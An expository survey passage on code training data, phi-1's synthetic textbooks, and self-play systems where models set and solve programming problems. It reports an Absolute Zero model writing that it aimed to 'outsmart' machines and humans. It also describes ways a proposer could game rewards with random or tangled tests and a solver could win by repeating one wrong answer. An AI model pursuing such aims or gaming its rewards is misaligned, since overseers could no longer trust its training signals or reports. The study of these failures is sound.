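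The version without pretraining is the most relevant to a textbook-only learner. It started from random settings and learned only from contest problems and submissions, yet it solved about half as many problems as the best version. It learned to read the problem statements from those same 13,328 problems. But it also had 12 million human programs written for the same kind of task it was tested on, far more than textbooks could provide.

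*How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (2024) studies how code affects abilities other than programming by comparing models pretrained on text with different shares of code. On tests of whether a model can apply what it has learned to new combinations, such as unfamiliar sentence structures, models pretrained on more code did not reach their final accuracy any sooner than the others.

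Filtering has had modest effects in some experiments and large ones in others. Stack-Edu is a filtered code collection intended to contain only files useful for teaching. *Rewriting Pre-Training Data Boosts LLM Performance in Math and Code* (Fujii, Tajima and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. A language model graded 500,000 code fragments from 0 to 5 for educational and structural quality, and smaller programs learned to predict the grades. Keeping only files with a predicted grade of 3 or more cut the collection from 450 billion tokens to 125 billion. Models trained on the result learned faster and did better on HumanEval than models trained on the unfiltered files.

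Fujii and colleagues also tested filters one at a time. They trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on 50 billion more tokens, 16% of them code, and changed only the code between runs. Removing the tenth of Python files that did not compile helped slightly. They then scored the remaining files with Pylint, a program that checks code for common mistakes and breaches of style rules. Removing the third that scored below 7 out of 10 added a little over one point on HumanEval. Filtering by a large language model's grades as well added less than one point. Llama-3.1-8B could already program, and a filter can do much more for a small model trained from scratch, as the Microsoft experiment showed.

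Filtering may also matter less as training runs grow. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that unfiltered web text eventually overtakes filtered text if the training run is large enough, because even poor pages contain something useful. The crossover point depends on the filter and can be as high as about 10<sup>30</sup> arithmetic operations. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training a trillion-parameter model on 20 trillion tokens takes about 10<sup>26</sup>. The experiments used plain pretraining without synthetic data, and the researchers still expect filtering to matter when computing power is limited. A small, clean library would therefore help most at the start of a learner's training, and its small size would limit the learner more as the training run grew.

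### phi-1 and its synthetic textbooks

Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Textbooks Are All You Need*, began by reading random samples of public Python code and judged much of it a poor way to learn. Many files made no sense without other files. Many did nothing more than set options or define constants, and in others the interesting logic sat inside long, undocumented functions. The researchers guessed that a language model, like a student, would learn better from examples that were clear, self-contained, instructive and balanced across topics. They built three datasets to test the idea:

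| Dataset | Tokens | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered code | About 6 billion | Python files from GitHub and posts from the question site Stack Overflow |
| Synthetic textbooks | Under 1 billion | Written by GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model |
| Synthetic exercises | About 180 million | Written by GPT-3.5 |

The filtered code came from a collection of more than 35 billion tokens. GPT-4 graded about 100,000 samples by their "educational value for a student whose goal is to learn basic coding concepts". A simple classifier trained on these grades then picked out the best files.

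The textbooks mixed explanations with short pieces of code. One passage defines a singular matrix, then gives a function that tests for one and runs it on an example. A language model given the same prompt repeatedly tends to write nearly the same textbook each time, so the researchers varied the topic and the intended reader. Each of the 880,000 exercises gave the name and description of a Python function, followed by a solution. The researchers varied the exercises by constraining the function names. In one exercise, for a word-guessing game, the function returns the letters of the word that the player has not yet guessed.

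The model, phi-1, had 1.3 billion parameters. The first stage of its training made about eight passes over the filtered code and the textbooks, some 50 billion tokens in all, and took less than four days on eight graphics processors. The model then solved 29% of HumanEval. Seven more hours of training on the exercises raised its score to 50.6%. StarCoder, an open model with 12 times as many parameters and over 100 times as much training data, scored 33.6%, or 40.8% with a specially designed prompt. phi-1 also solved 55.5% of MBPP, a collection of mostly basic Python problems.

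The researchers trained a smaller model, with 350 million parameters, on different combinations of the data. Its scores show roughly what each part contributed:

| Training data for the smaller model | HumanEval |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered GitHub and Stack Overflow code | 12.2% |
| Filtered code | 17.7% |
| Filtered code and synthetic textbooks | 20.1% |
| The same, then synthetic exercises | 45% |

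The textbooks added only 2.4 points on HumanEval, or about four of its 164 problems. The exercises added about 25 points, although they made up less than 3% of the tokens. HumanEval scores can also change for reasons unrelated to data. In an early test for Mellum 2, training a model to predict one additional token raised its HumanEval score from 20.7% to 31.1% and left its MBPP score unchanged. A difference of four problems is therefore too small to show that the textbooks helped. They may still have prepared the model to benefit from the exercises, but Gunasekar and colleagues do not report a version trained on the exercises without the textbooks.

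Training on the exercises also improved phi-1 at tasks they didn't cover. It could write a small game with the graphics library Pygame, which the exercises never use, while the earlier version called the right kinds of function but got the logic wrong. Gunasekar and colleagues suggest that the exercises helped the model organise knowledge from pretraining. That knowledge most likely came from the GitHub files, so a learner trained only on textbooks could use Pygame only if one of the books explained it.

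phi-1 still had clear weaknesses. It could write only Python, knew little about less common libraries, and did much worse when a request contained grammatical mistakes.

### How much of the web phi-1 contained

phi-1 was not a textbook-only learner. About six-sevenths of its pretraining text came directly from GitHub and Stack Overflow. The filter that selected this text depended on GPT-4's grades and on features taken from another code model, which had itself trained on a large collection of code.

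The synthetic books and exercises brought in web data indirectly, because GPT-3.5 wrote them after training on far more text than phi-1 did. Its chapter on matrices, for example, could draw on any explanation of matrices in its training data. In effect, phi-1 learned from a small, orderly selection of that data. Phi-1 beat GPT-3.5's reported score of 47% on HumanEval, which Gunasekar and colleagues consider plausible for a model specialized in one narrow task. They also noticed many errors in GPT-3.5's text, but phi-1 learned well despite them.

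Human-written textbooks also condense other people's experience, so learning from a selection does not depend on a machine teacher. A good library could supply as much text as the synthetic textbooks, which amounted to fewer than 5,000 ordinary books, but phi-1's exercises would be harder to match. If each of 1,000 programming textbooks contained 200 exercises, a generous guess, there would be 200,000 in total, less than a quarter of phi-1's number, and many would have no printed solution. The exercises accounted for most of phi-1's gain, so a textbook-only learner would have to make most of its own.

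### Whether the exercises resembled the test

A second objection is that phi-1 may have been trained on problems very like those in HumanEval. Its training exercises and HumanEval's problems are both short Python functions with written descriptions. GPT-3.5, which generated the exercises, could easily have been trained on HumanEval's problems, since OpenAI published them in 2021. Gunasekar and colleagues ran three checks for this overlap.

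They first searched for any sequence of 13 words that appeared in both sets of problem descriptions. Only four test problems had a match, all coincidental. In one pair, both descriptions explained that the frequency of an integer is the number of times it appears in a list, but the tasks were different. This rules out copying, but some problems could still be close imitations.

For the second check, a separate team that had not seen the exercises wrote 50 unusual problems. One asks for a function that sorts two lists, joins them, squares every second number, drops the small ones and removes duplicates. GPT-4 graded each model's solutions, so the scores in the last column are not pass rates:

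| Model | Parameters | Training data (tokens) | HumanEval | Grade on the 50 new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen | 16.1 billion | 577 billion | 29% | 38% |
| StarCoder | 15.5 billion | 1 trillion | 34% | 51% |
| phi-1 before the exercises | 1.3 billion | 7 billion | 29% | 37% |
| phi-1-small | 350 million | 7 billion | 45% | 45% |
| phi-1 | 1.3 billion | 7 billion | 51% | 52% |

Gunasekar and colleagues conclude that the new problems give the same ranking as HumanEval and that phi-1 is again well ahead of StarCoder, but their figures don't support either claim. phi-1's lead over StarCoder shrank from 17 points on HumanEval to one on the new problems, and phi-1-small went from 11 points ahead of StarCoder to six behind. The exercises raised phi-1's grade on the unfamiliar problems from 37% to 52%, but they helped more with problems like HumanEval's.

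The third check was the most thorough. The researchers measured how similar each exercise was to each HumanEval problem, comparing both the general content and the structure of the code while ignoring the names of variables. They then removed the similar exercises and trained phi-1 again. The strictest version removed 354,000 exercises, or 40%. They also split the HumanEval problems into those with a close match among the original exercises and those without one:

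| HumanEval problems | phi-1 | phi-1 after removing similar exercises | StarCoder with special prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light removal: 71 with a close match | 81.7% | 74.6% | 57.7% |
| Light removal: 93 without | 26.9% | 32.3% | 29.0% |
| Strict removal: 116 with a close match | 59.5% | 52.6% | 45.7% |
| Strict removal: 48 without | 29.2% | 27.1% | 31.2% |

Phi-1 scored 45.1% overall after the strict removal, still ahead of StarCoder's 41.5%, which is good evidence against simple memorisation. StarCoder never trained on these exercises but also did much better on the problems with a close match, so those problems were probably easier or more common types.

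But phi-1's lead over StarCoder came entirely from problems that closely matched the short exercises it had practised. On the rest, it did about as well as StarCoder, which was still impressive for a model of its size with so little training data.

After training on 10.6 trillion tokens but before any fine-tuning, Mellum 2 scored 41.5% on HumanEval, nine points below phi-1. Developers would still be unlikely to choose phi-1 over Mellum 2 for a real project, because phi-1 covered only one language and few libraries. HumanEval measures roughly what a textbook teaches, so a high score is little evidence that a model has learned what textbooks leave out.

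### Rewriting code and writing whole books

In *Textbooks Are All You Need II*, Li, Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft applied the idea to common-sense reasoning in ordinary language with a model called phi-1.5. Although phi-1.5 was not trained to follow instructions, it could do some of what a trained assistant does. *Textbooks Are All You Need II* tentatively attributes this to the exercises and answers in its synthetic textbooks. Microsoft later developed phi-2 and phi-3. Other researchers increasingly used models to rewrite existing text, because a model that writes from scratch tends to repeat itself.

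Fujii and colleagues used Meta's Llama-3.3-70B to improve the Python files that had passed their filters. The model first tidied the code to follow Google's style guide, with clear names, short functions and proper error handling. It then removed dependencies on other files, replaced slow algorithms and turned trivial files into instructive examples. In effect, these two steps corrected the faults that Gunasekar and colleagues had criticized. The resulting dataset, SwallowCode, contains 16.1 billion tokens.

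The researchers compared SwallowCode with Stack-Edu using the training set-up from their filter tests. Llama-3.1-8B scored 17 points higher on HumanEval after training on SwallowCode than on Stack-Edu. The first rewriting step added at least seven points and the second at least five, while the filters added one or two. A second model, Qwen2-7B, gained 10.3 points. The researchers searched the rewritten files for HumanEval problems and found no close copies.

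Fujii and colleagues chose to rewrite real programs rather than generate new ones because rewriting keeps much of the original variety. But the rewriting model has to understand what a confusing file was meant to do, and it learned to do that from web-scale data. A learner trained only on textbooks would not have such a model to start with. It could run rewritten code to check that the output had not changed, but it would first have to become good enough to write an improved version.

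Much repository code also lacks any description of what it does. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *BatCoder*, had a model describe a piece of code, then rebuild the code from the description alone. The reward depended on how closely the new code resembled the original. A vague description makes the code hard to rebuild, so the model learned to describe code as well as write it. A 7-billion-parameter version, which started from a model pretrained on web-scale data, scored 83.5% on HumanEval. The method also needs existing code. A model trained only on textbooks would need the method less, because its books already explain their examples, but it could apply the method to programs it had written itself.

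The largest test of synthetic textbooks so far treated each book as a whole document. In *Beyond Rephrasing*, Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026) produced 686,000 textbooks, totaling 32 billion tokens, on more than 15,000 subjects. For each subject, a program collected passages from an existing pretraining collection and sorted them into topics. One language model planned the contents, and another wrote each section, given several of the source passages. A typical book was about 44,000 tokens long, much shorter than a printed textbook.

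The researchers then gave a partly trained model 200 billion more tokens. They changed only the 8% that consisted of books. One version received ordinary books from the existing collection and another received whole synthetic books. A third received the same synthetic text cut into separate sections. The scores on five programming tests were as follows:

| Test | Ordinary books | Whole synthetic books | Same text, separate sections |
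|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ (HumanEval with more tests) | 65.8% | 69.8% | 64.6% |
| MBPP+ (basic Python with more tests) | 66.3% | 69.1% | 68.0% |
| LiveCodeBench (recent contest problems) | 25.9% | 25.7% | 25.5% |
| BigCodeBench (tasks that use many libraries) | 46.6% | 46.8% | 45.4% |
| BigCodeBench-Hard | 21.0% | 19.6% | 16.2% |

Models trained on whole synthetic books did better on short functions than models trained on ordinary books, but about the same or slightly worse on contest problems and tasks that use many libraries. Phi-1 showed the same pattern. The researchers trained each version only once, so differences of a point or two could be chance.

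Cutting the books into sections lowered the average score on the programming tests by 2.2 points, even though the text was identical. Joining sections from different books into documents of the same length did no better across all 28 tests, so the order of the material seems to matter as well as its length. Human-written textbooks have a planned order, with each chapter building on earlier ones, but a model trained only on textbooks would benefit from that order only if its training kept long stretches of each book together.

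The ordinary books in this experiment also did nearly as well as the synthetic ones, averaging 45.1% against 46.2% on the programming tests, which is mildly encouraging for human-written text. But the model had already trained on web-scale data, and the other 92% of the new text was the same in every version. None of these experiments trained a model on human-written textbooks alone, so they cannot show how much a model starting from random settings would learn from such books.

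Developers now use rewriting on a far larger scale than the 7 billion tokens of phi-1. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a pretraining collection with over 8 trillion synthetic tokens, of which about 800 billion are code and most of the rest is rephrased web text. Machine-written text has also spread into web data and become hard to separate from it. When Kojic and colleagues first trained Mellum 2 as an assistant, its output identified it as a Google product, presumably because of chatbot text on the web, since they had used no Google model to write its synthetic data. Books printed before chatbots existed contain no such text, so they are a cleaner test of what a machine can learn from human writing.

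## Models that set and solve their own programming problems, 2022 to 2026

A learner that writes its own exercises, instead of getting them from a stronger model as phi-1 did, also has to check them and keep them at a useful difficulty. In 2022, researchers began testing whether language models could do this, first with short puzzles and later with bugs in large software projects.

### Puzzles that an interpreter can check

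Haluptzok, Bowers and Kalai asked in *Language Models Can Teach Themselves to Program Better* whether self-play, which had worked in Go, could also teach a model a language such as Python. If a model invents a task in English, a person has to check that the tests match the description, so the researchers used programming puzzles instead. A puzzle is a function `f` that returns True only for a correct answer, and the solver writes a function that produces one. In one puzzle, `f` returns True if `c + 50000 == 174653`, and the solution returns `174653 - 50000`. Another requires a palindrome containing exactly 4,600 copies each of "Hello", "there" and "you!".

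The researchers began with 155 training puzzles and repeated four steps:

1. **Propose.** The model continues a list of existing puzzles with new ones. A program removes duplicates, puzzles that break Python's grammar, and puzzles with trivial answers such as a small whole number. About half fail these checks.
2. **Solve.** The model writes 128 attempted solutions to each remaining puzzle.
3. **Check.** The interpreter runs every attempt, with a limit of one second, and the system keeps up to eight of the shortest correct ones.
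4. **Train.** The model trains on the puzzles together with their correct solutions.

They used three open models with 125 million to 2.7 billion parameters, all pretrained on a text collection that included a large sample of GitHub code. The first round produced 25,000 puzzle-solution pairs and the second a million. They also collected a million pairs from OpenAI's Codex. The largest of the three models then attempted 228 new puzzles, with 100 tries at each:

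| Further training data | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| None | 7.5% |
| 635 correct solutions to the original training puzzles | 10.5% |
| A million checked pairs from the 125-million-parameter model | 15.4% |
| A million checked pairs from the 1.3-billion-parameter model | 18.9% |
| A million checked pairs of its own | 20.6% |
| A million unchecked pairs from Codex | 21.5% |
| A million checked pairs from Codex | 38.2% |

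With data from the same source, checking by the interpreter raised the score from 21.5% to 38.2%. Pairs written by a model with a twentieth of the parameters still doubled the larger model's score, because the interpreter had removed the smaller model's mistakes. This is encouraging for a textbook-only learner, since a weak programmer with an interpreter can produce practice material much better than its average work.

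However, even after checking, the smaller models' pairs were far less useful than Codex's, and larger models wrote more varied puzzles. The second round of self-training used 40 times as many pairs as the first but added little, and the researchers stopped there because of the cost. The procedure did not reward the model for setting puzzles suited to its current level.

### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

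By 2025, the standard way to train a model on checkable problems was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model receives a question with a known answer, writes out its reasoning and gives a final answer. A program checks the answer, and training makes the reasoning and answers from successful attempts more likely. Nobody has to write or grade the reasoning. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's o1 as among the first models to use the idea on a large scale. The turning point for open research was DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek published in early 2025. DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model, without first showing it examples of reasoning by people or other models. Despite its name, R1-Zero relied more on human work than AlphaGo Zero did, because the base model had already trained on a vast body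 of text and people had collected the questions and answers.

Researchers disagree about whether this training gives a model new ability or draws out what it could already do. The reward rule can only strengthen attempts that the model makes. Suppose a base model solves a problem in 5% of attempts and the trained model solves it in 60%. The base model already had a 99.4% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. On the second view, training mostly removes the need to make many attempts and pick out the correct one.

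The counterargument is that small gains in reliability accumulate over a long answer. Raising the chance of choosing each token correctly from 90% to 99% can turn a 200-token program that the model would almost never get right into one it regularly does. The base model could have written the same program only in the sense that a Go player making random moves could beat a champion.

The puzzle experiment gives this second view some support, although it trained the model to imitate correct solutions instead of using a reward rule. With 100 attempts per puzzle, the model's score rose from 7.5% to 20.6%, so after training it solved puzzles that it had previously failed in 100 attempts. It might have solved the same puzzles before training if given 10,000 attempts at each. In either case, the only new information it received was whether its answers were right.

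### Absolute Zero: problems made from programs, inputs and outputs

RLVR removes the need for human-written solutions but still needs a supply of questions with known answers. In Absolute Zero, the system that Zhao and colleagues built, the model writes those as well. Every problem comes from three linked pieces, a program, an input and the output that the program gives for that input. The system hides one of them and asks the model to find it. For a program that subtracts the smallest number in a list from the largest, the problems might look like this:

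| Type of problem | Given to the solver | To be found | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | The program and the input `[3, 9, 4]` | The output, 6 | Compare with the real output |
| Abduction | The program and the output 6 | An input that produces it | Run the program on the suggested input, so `[0, 6]` is also correct |
| Induction | Several inputs with their outputs, and a short description | The program | Run the suggested program on inputs the solver has not seen |

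The proposer writes a program and an input, and Python computes the output, so the model never has to supply the correct answer. The system accepts a problem only if the program runs without error, avoids certain packages that could damage the computer, and gives the same output when run twice. For induction problems, the proposer takes a program from an earlier problem and writes new inputs and a description. The solver sees only half of the input-output pairs, so a program that merely listed those answers would fail on the other half.

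Solving these problems takes careful reasoning even when the programs are short. In one abduction problem, a program searched a list for a run of numbers with a given total, and the solver had to find an input that made the program return 1. The solver tried `[1, 2]`, worked through the program in writing and saw that the input would fail. After several more attempts it found `[2, -1, 1]`, which differed from the proposer's input but was also correct.

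The proposer's reward depends on the solve rate, s, which is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed:

reward = 1 − s if s is between 0 and 1, and 0 if s is exactly 0 or 1

The proposer earns 0.75 if the solver succeeds in two of eight attempts, and nothing if the solver always or never succeeds. It therefore earns nothing for asking the solver to invert a cryptographic function, but can still earn a reward for long multiplication if the solver occasionally gets the answer right.

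Zhao and colleagues started with a single hand-written example, the identity function, which returns whatever it receives. The base model used it to write a first set of problems before training. After that, each request for a new problem included some earlier ones and an instruction to write something different. They note that the model could have started without the example.

One model both set and solved the problems, and it learned from both tasks. The system compared each reward with the average for the same role and type of problem, which made six averages in all. With a single average, the system would have treated mediocre attempts at easy types of problem as successes and good attempts at hard types as failures.

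The main results were for a 7-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder:

| Test | Before self-play | After |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ (short Python functions) | 80.5% | 83.5% |
| MBPP+ (basic Python) | 69.3% | 69.6% |
| LiveCodeBench (contest problems) | 19.9% | 31.7% |
| Average of the three coding tests | 56.6% | 61.6% |
| Average of six mathematics tests | 23.9% | 39.1% |

Almost all the improvement in coding was on contest problems. The best comparable model trained on about 12,000 human-selected problems averaged 61.3% on the coding tests, so self-set problems worked about as well. Models trained on human-written mathematics questions still did better on mathematics, averaging up to 45.8%.

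The 15-point gain in mathematics is remarkable because the model practised only on programs, and it bears on the dispute about RLVR. Predicting a program's output teaches careful step-by-step working but not the theorems that competition questions rely on. Most likely the model had met the theorems in pretraining, and practice made it better at using them. Results for the general-purpose version of the same base model fit this explanation. Self-play raised its mathematics average from 27.5% to 38.4%, close to the 37.0% scored by the version that Alibaba had trained in the usual way to follow instructions.

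Larger models gained more overall, but not in programming. The coding average rose by 3.7 points for a 3-billion-parameter model, 5.0 for the 7-billion one and 3.6 for a 14-billion one, while their mathematics scores rose by 7.7, 15.2 and 22.8 points respectively. Llama-3.1-8B, which started with a coding average of only 28.5%, gained 3.1 points from self-play, compared with 5.2 for a version trained on human-written mathematics questions.

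"Zero data" in the paper's subtitle means no human-written practice problems. Absolute Zero requires a pretrained model, and the one it used, which was pretrained on the web, passed more than half of the coding tests before setting itself any problems. A textbook-only learner could run the same procedure and would surely understand the identity function, but many more of its early programs would fail to run and many more of its problems would be too hard for it.

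Most of the benefit came from training the model to solve problems. When the researchers trained only the solver, and the proposer used the same model without training of its own, the general-purpose 7-billion-parameter model's combined average was 45.4% instead of 46.8%. Restricting practice to deduction problems had a larger effect, lowering the average to 43.3%. Zhao and colleagues also report that the Llama version once wrote that its aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". They take this as a reason to supervise systems that choose their own training.

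### Breaking and repairing real software

Absolute Zero's programs are short and stand alone, while most professional programming means changing large projects that other people wrote. Meta's Self-play SWE-RL, first released in December 2025, moved self-play into such projects. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* that somebody who practised only with a Python interpreter would learn Python thoroughly but not what real projects contain. SPICE, a related system for general reasoning, draws its problems from a collection of documents for similar reasons.

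Each training environment in Self-play SWE-RL holds a project's source code and the other software it needs to run. The model receives no bug reports, no list of tests and no instructions for running them. It plays two roles in turn, one creating a bug and the other repairing it:

1. The bug-maker explores the project, works out how to run its tests, and damages the code in a way that makes some of them fail.
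2. It deletes or weakens the tests that reveal the damage, so the faulty project now passes.
3. The solver receives the faulty project together with the missing tests, and has to make them pass without breaking anything else.

The missing tests take the place of a written bug report. They come from the project itself, whose developers had already mostly defined correct behaviour, so the bug-maker doesn't have to invent a definition.

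The system then checks that each bug is real. The chosen tests must pass on the original code, and some must fail on the damaged code. The system also restores the changed files one at a time, and at least one failing test must pass again each time, which shows that every changed file contributed to the bug. Before marking a repair, the system puts back the original test files in case the solver has altered them. It also erases the project's history so that the solver can't look up the original code there. The system turns failed repairs into new bugs, which resemble the mistakes programmers make while trying to fix something.

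The bug-maker's reward resembles the proposer's reward in Absolute Zero but adds penalties. With s again as the solve rate, the reward is 1 − 1.8s when 0 < s < 1, and −0.8 when s is 0 or 1.

| Solve rate | Proposer's reward in Absolute Zero | Bug-maker's reward in Self-play SWE-RL |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.80 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | −0.35 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.80 |
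| Problem fails the checks | −1 | −1 |

The reward formulas in Absolute Zero and Self-play SWE-RL rank valid problems in the same order. For any problem that passes the checks, the Self-play SWE-RL reward is 1.8 times the Absolute Zero reward, minus 0.8. The formulas differ in how they treat a valid problem that is useless because it is too easy or too hard. Absolute Zero scores it a full point above an invalid problem, while Self-play SWE-RL scores it only 0.2 above.

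Both formulas reward problems that are hard but not nearly impossible, partly because the system estimates the solve rate from a few attempts. If the solver's true chance of success is p and it makes eight attempts, the average reward under Absolute Zero's formula is

(1 − p) − (1 − p)<sup>8</sup>

The second term removes the credit when all eight attempts fail. A bug that the solver can repair 5% of the time will look impossible, and earn nothing, in about two out of three groups of eight attempts. The average reward is highest when p is about 0.26, which is also true of Self-play SWE-RL's formula. Wei and colleagues put the best value at around 0.2.

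The researchers began with a 32-billion-parameter Meta model that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. Self-play raised its score by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and by 7.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, or about 52 and 57 more problems solved. They also trained the same model on the same projects conventionally, using human-written bug descriptions and the accompanying tests. The self-play model stayed ahead of the conventional one on both benchmarks throughout training, even though the benchmarks describe each bug in English and it had practised only on bugs described by tests. The researchers put the measurement error at around two points on SWE-bench Verified. The gain over the starting model is well beyond that, but a small lead over the conventional model at any one point in training would mean little.

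Further experiments tested the parts of the method separately. A model trained only to make bugs became worse at repairing them. A model trained only to repair bugs saved from earlier self-play improved, but less than one that kept getting new bugs. When the researchers removed the solve rate from the bug-maker's reward and rewarded it for any valid bug, the results were almost as good. They suggest that a single noisy number carries little information about what made a bug hard. In both systems, a steady supply of new valid problems mattered much more than the exact reward for setting them.

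The instructions given to the bug-maker also affected the result. When the researchers just asked for bugs, it tended to make one-line changes such as replacing 0 with 1, which taught the solver little. Asking it to delete large pieces of code produced better practice, because the solver had to understand the project well enough to rebuild them. Mixing these deletions with realistic bugs, made by undoing past changes in the project's history, worked best. Self-play SWE-RL needs no human-written bug reports, but it relies on a great deal of human code, tests and project history, none of which a textbook contains.

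### How self-set problems go wrong

An unchecked problem can do more harm than a wrong answer. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, rebuilt a system like Absolute Zero in which the model predicts what a program will print. They varied a filter, which admitted a problem only if its program ran successfully and printed the same thing twice, and the solver's reward, which depended either on the program's real output or on how many of the solver's 16 answers agreed. The model's accuracy before training was about 14%.

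| Solver's reward | Accuracy with the filter | Accuracy without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| For matching the real output | 71% | 0.2% to 0.6% |
| For agreeing with its other answers | 67% | 0.2% to 0.7% |

Without the filter, training made the model almost useless at the task, whichever reward it received. Some of the proposer's programs had no single correct output, for example because the output depended on the order in which Python stored the members of a set or on how it displayed a decimal number. A reward for matching such an output is close to random. With the agreement reward, the solver could earn full marks by giving the same wrong answer 16 times, and nothing in the training could then correct it.

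With the filter in place, the agreement reward worked nearly as well as a reward based on real answers. The researchers repeated the experiment in a small invented language with 15 operations, whose programs always have exactly one output. There the filter mattered much less when the reward used real answers. Accuracy without it was 50% to 58%, compared with 53% before training. The agreement reward still failed without the filter, with accuracy of 18% to 38%. When the researchers let through 5% of the programs that should have failed, the gap between the reward and the solver's true accuracy rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but the solver's scores on separate tests still looked normal.

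A filter like this cannot stop a proposer that controls the tests. Wei and colleagues point out that a bug-maker could write a test that fails at random, at whatever rate earns it the most reward. Nothing the solver does can then improve its success rate, so it learns nothing. Requiring the test to give the same result each time would not help, because the bug-maker could make the result depend unpredictably but repeatably on the exact text of the solver's code. Even with fixed tests, the bug-maker could hide a random fault in code so tangled that the solver could not find it. They describe these as possibilities, not as things their model did. Still, they conclude that this kind of self-play should not be run to its limit, as self-play in Go can be, and they would keep the bug-maker close to its original instructions and to real code.

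Tests can also have the opposite fault and accept wrong programs. Such tests had already misled the small networks that learned BF, and AlphaCode needed human solutions to make its tests reliable. A model that writes both the program and its tests may overlook the same cases in both, and then the solver earns a reward for an incorrect program. Absolute Zero's hidden examples and Self-play SWE-RL's use of existing tests reduce this problem but do not remove it. Propose, Solve, Verify, a self-play system covered in the next section, replaces the tests with a proof checker.

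Even when every problem is valid, the problems may all become alike, which Wei and colleagues call a tunnel-vision strategy. If the solver finds long multiplication difficult, the proposer can keep the difficulty exactly right indefinitely by adding digits. *R-Diverse* (2026) identifies two reasons why such repetition can go unnoticed. Some systems compare new problems only with others in the same batch, so they return to the same kinds later. They also usually compare the wording, so they can miss that two problems that look different need the same reasoning. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) reports that the proposer stops producing anything new early in training, at about the time the solver stops improving, and that the usual measures of variety don't detect this. Its experiments used R-Zero, which rewards agreement among answers and has no outside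 verifier, so code-based systems may be less affected.

According to the survey *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026), proposers also tend towards tidy, familiar tasks like those in their pretraining text, at least where no program can judge the result. If the same is true of code, a learner trained only on textbooks would mostly set itself textbook exercises. It would get good practice in algorithms, but little in reading an unfamiliar project or fixing someone else's mistakes.

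### The 2026 remedies

Several groups responded in 2026 by giving self-play an external target. At Stanford, Choi, Kaya and colleagues (*Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to put bugs into correct Python functions and then repair them. To find out whether this practice was realistic, they collected four faulty versions, from different sources, of each of 127 programming tasks that the model had not trained on. Plain self-play improved the model's repairs at first, but later in training they got worse, especially on bugs written by people. The unit tests checked that each bug the model created broke the program, but not whether a person would make such a mistake.

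To address this, they used 900 reference bugs, with equal numbers from each of the four kinds of source. The solver practised on some of these and on bugs the model had made, and the bug-maker received extra reward when its changes resembled the reference bugs.

| Source of the bug | Repaired after plain self-play | Repaired after anchored self-play |
|---|---|---|
| People | 63.7% | 65.0% |
| People editing a model's wrong program | 31.5% | 37.0% |
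| Mistakes by a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model | 8.7% | 21.3% |
| Mistakes by OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b | 12.6% | 21.3% |
| Average | 29.1% | 36.1% |

The model had averaged 25.8% before any self-play. Practice on the reference bugs alone gave 29.5% and the bonus alone gave 30.9%, so the two worked much better together. As few as 50 reference bugs gave some benefit. But the gain on the 127 bugs written by people was only 1.3 points, or fewer than two bugs. Most of the improvement was on mistakes made by language models, and half the reference bugs came from the same two models as the test bugs. The method steers self-play towards a chosen kind of bug, but somebody still has to collect good examples of that kind.

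Absolute Zero gives the same reward for any two problems with the same solve rate, even if one teaches the model far more. *CompassPlay* (2026) instead bases the reward on how training on a problem would change the model's parameters. The system computes the direction of that change for each new problem and for 32 human-written mathematics problems with solutions. The proposer's reward rises with the cosine of the angle between the two directions, which is 1 when they are the same, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. The 32 problems are never used for practice.

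The experiment used the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as Absolute Zero's main result, with a partly different set of tests:

| Training | Average on three coding tests | Average on five mathematics tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.6% | 40.5% |
| Solver only (one run) | 55.0% | 48.0% |
| Absolute Zero's reward | 56.9% | 47.7% |
| CompassPlay's reward | 58.4% | 50.4% |

CompassPlay scored 1.5 points higher on coding and 2.7 higher on mathematics than training with Absolute Zero's reward. Some of this gain came from extra computation, because a full run took 95 GPU-hours instead of 71. With computation held roughly equal, at 69 GPU-hours, its leads shrank to 1.0 and 0.7 points. A more important result is that training only the solver produced over 80% of the improvement in coding, which agrees with Zhao and colleagues' finding that training the proposer adds little.

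The same reward had an unintended effect in a theorem-proving experiment, where each reference was a theorem shown to the proposer. Copying that theorem was the easiest way to push the model in the same direction, and by the 75th round 96% of the eligible problems were near-copies. Multiplying the reward by a measure of how much the wording differed brought the figure below 0.5%. A textbook-only learner that used printed exercises as a guide would need a similar safeguard, or it might just rewrite the exercises with new variable names.

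Both remedies help a model choose better problems, but it can learn from a problem only if some of its attempts succeed and others fail. *SWE-growth* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happened when a 30-billion-parameter model made four attempts to repair each of 63 self-made bugs in real projects. All four attempts failed on 47 bugs and all four succeeded on three. Under the reward rule, these 50 bugs (79.4%) had no effect on the model, which could learn from only the other 13.

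This is strong evidence for one part of the drawing-out view. Reward alone cannot teach a model to do what it never does by chance, and on realistic software the model never solved most of its practice bugs. SWE-growth therefore adds a teacher, a second model that attempts the same bugs. The teacher solved 17 of the 47 bugs the student had failed to solve, at least once in four attempts. The student first learns by example from the teacher's reliable successes, then tries again. Bugs it can now solve some of the time go into reinforcement learning. After a short period of training by example, the student could sometimes solve three of five bugs it had never solved before, so they could be used for reinforcement learning.

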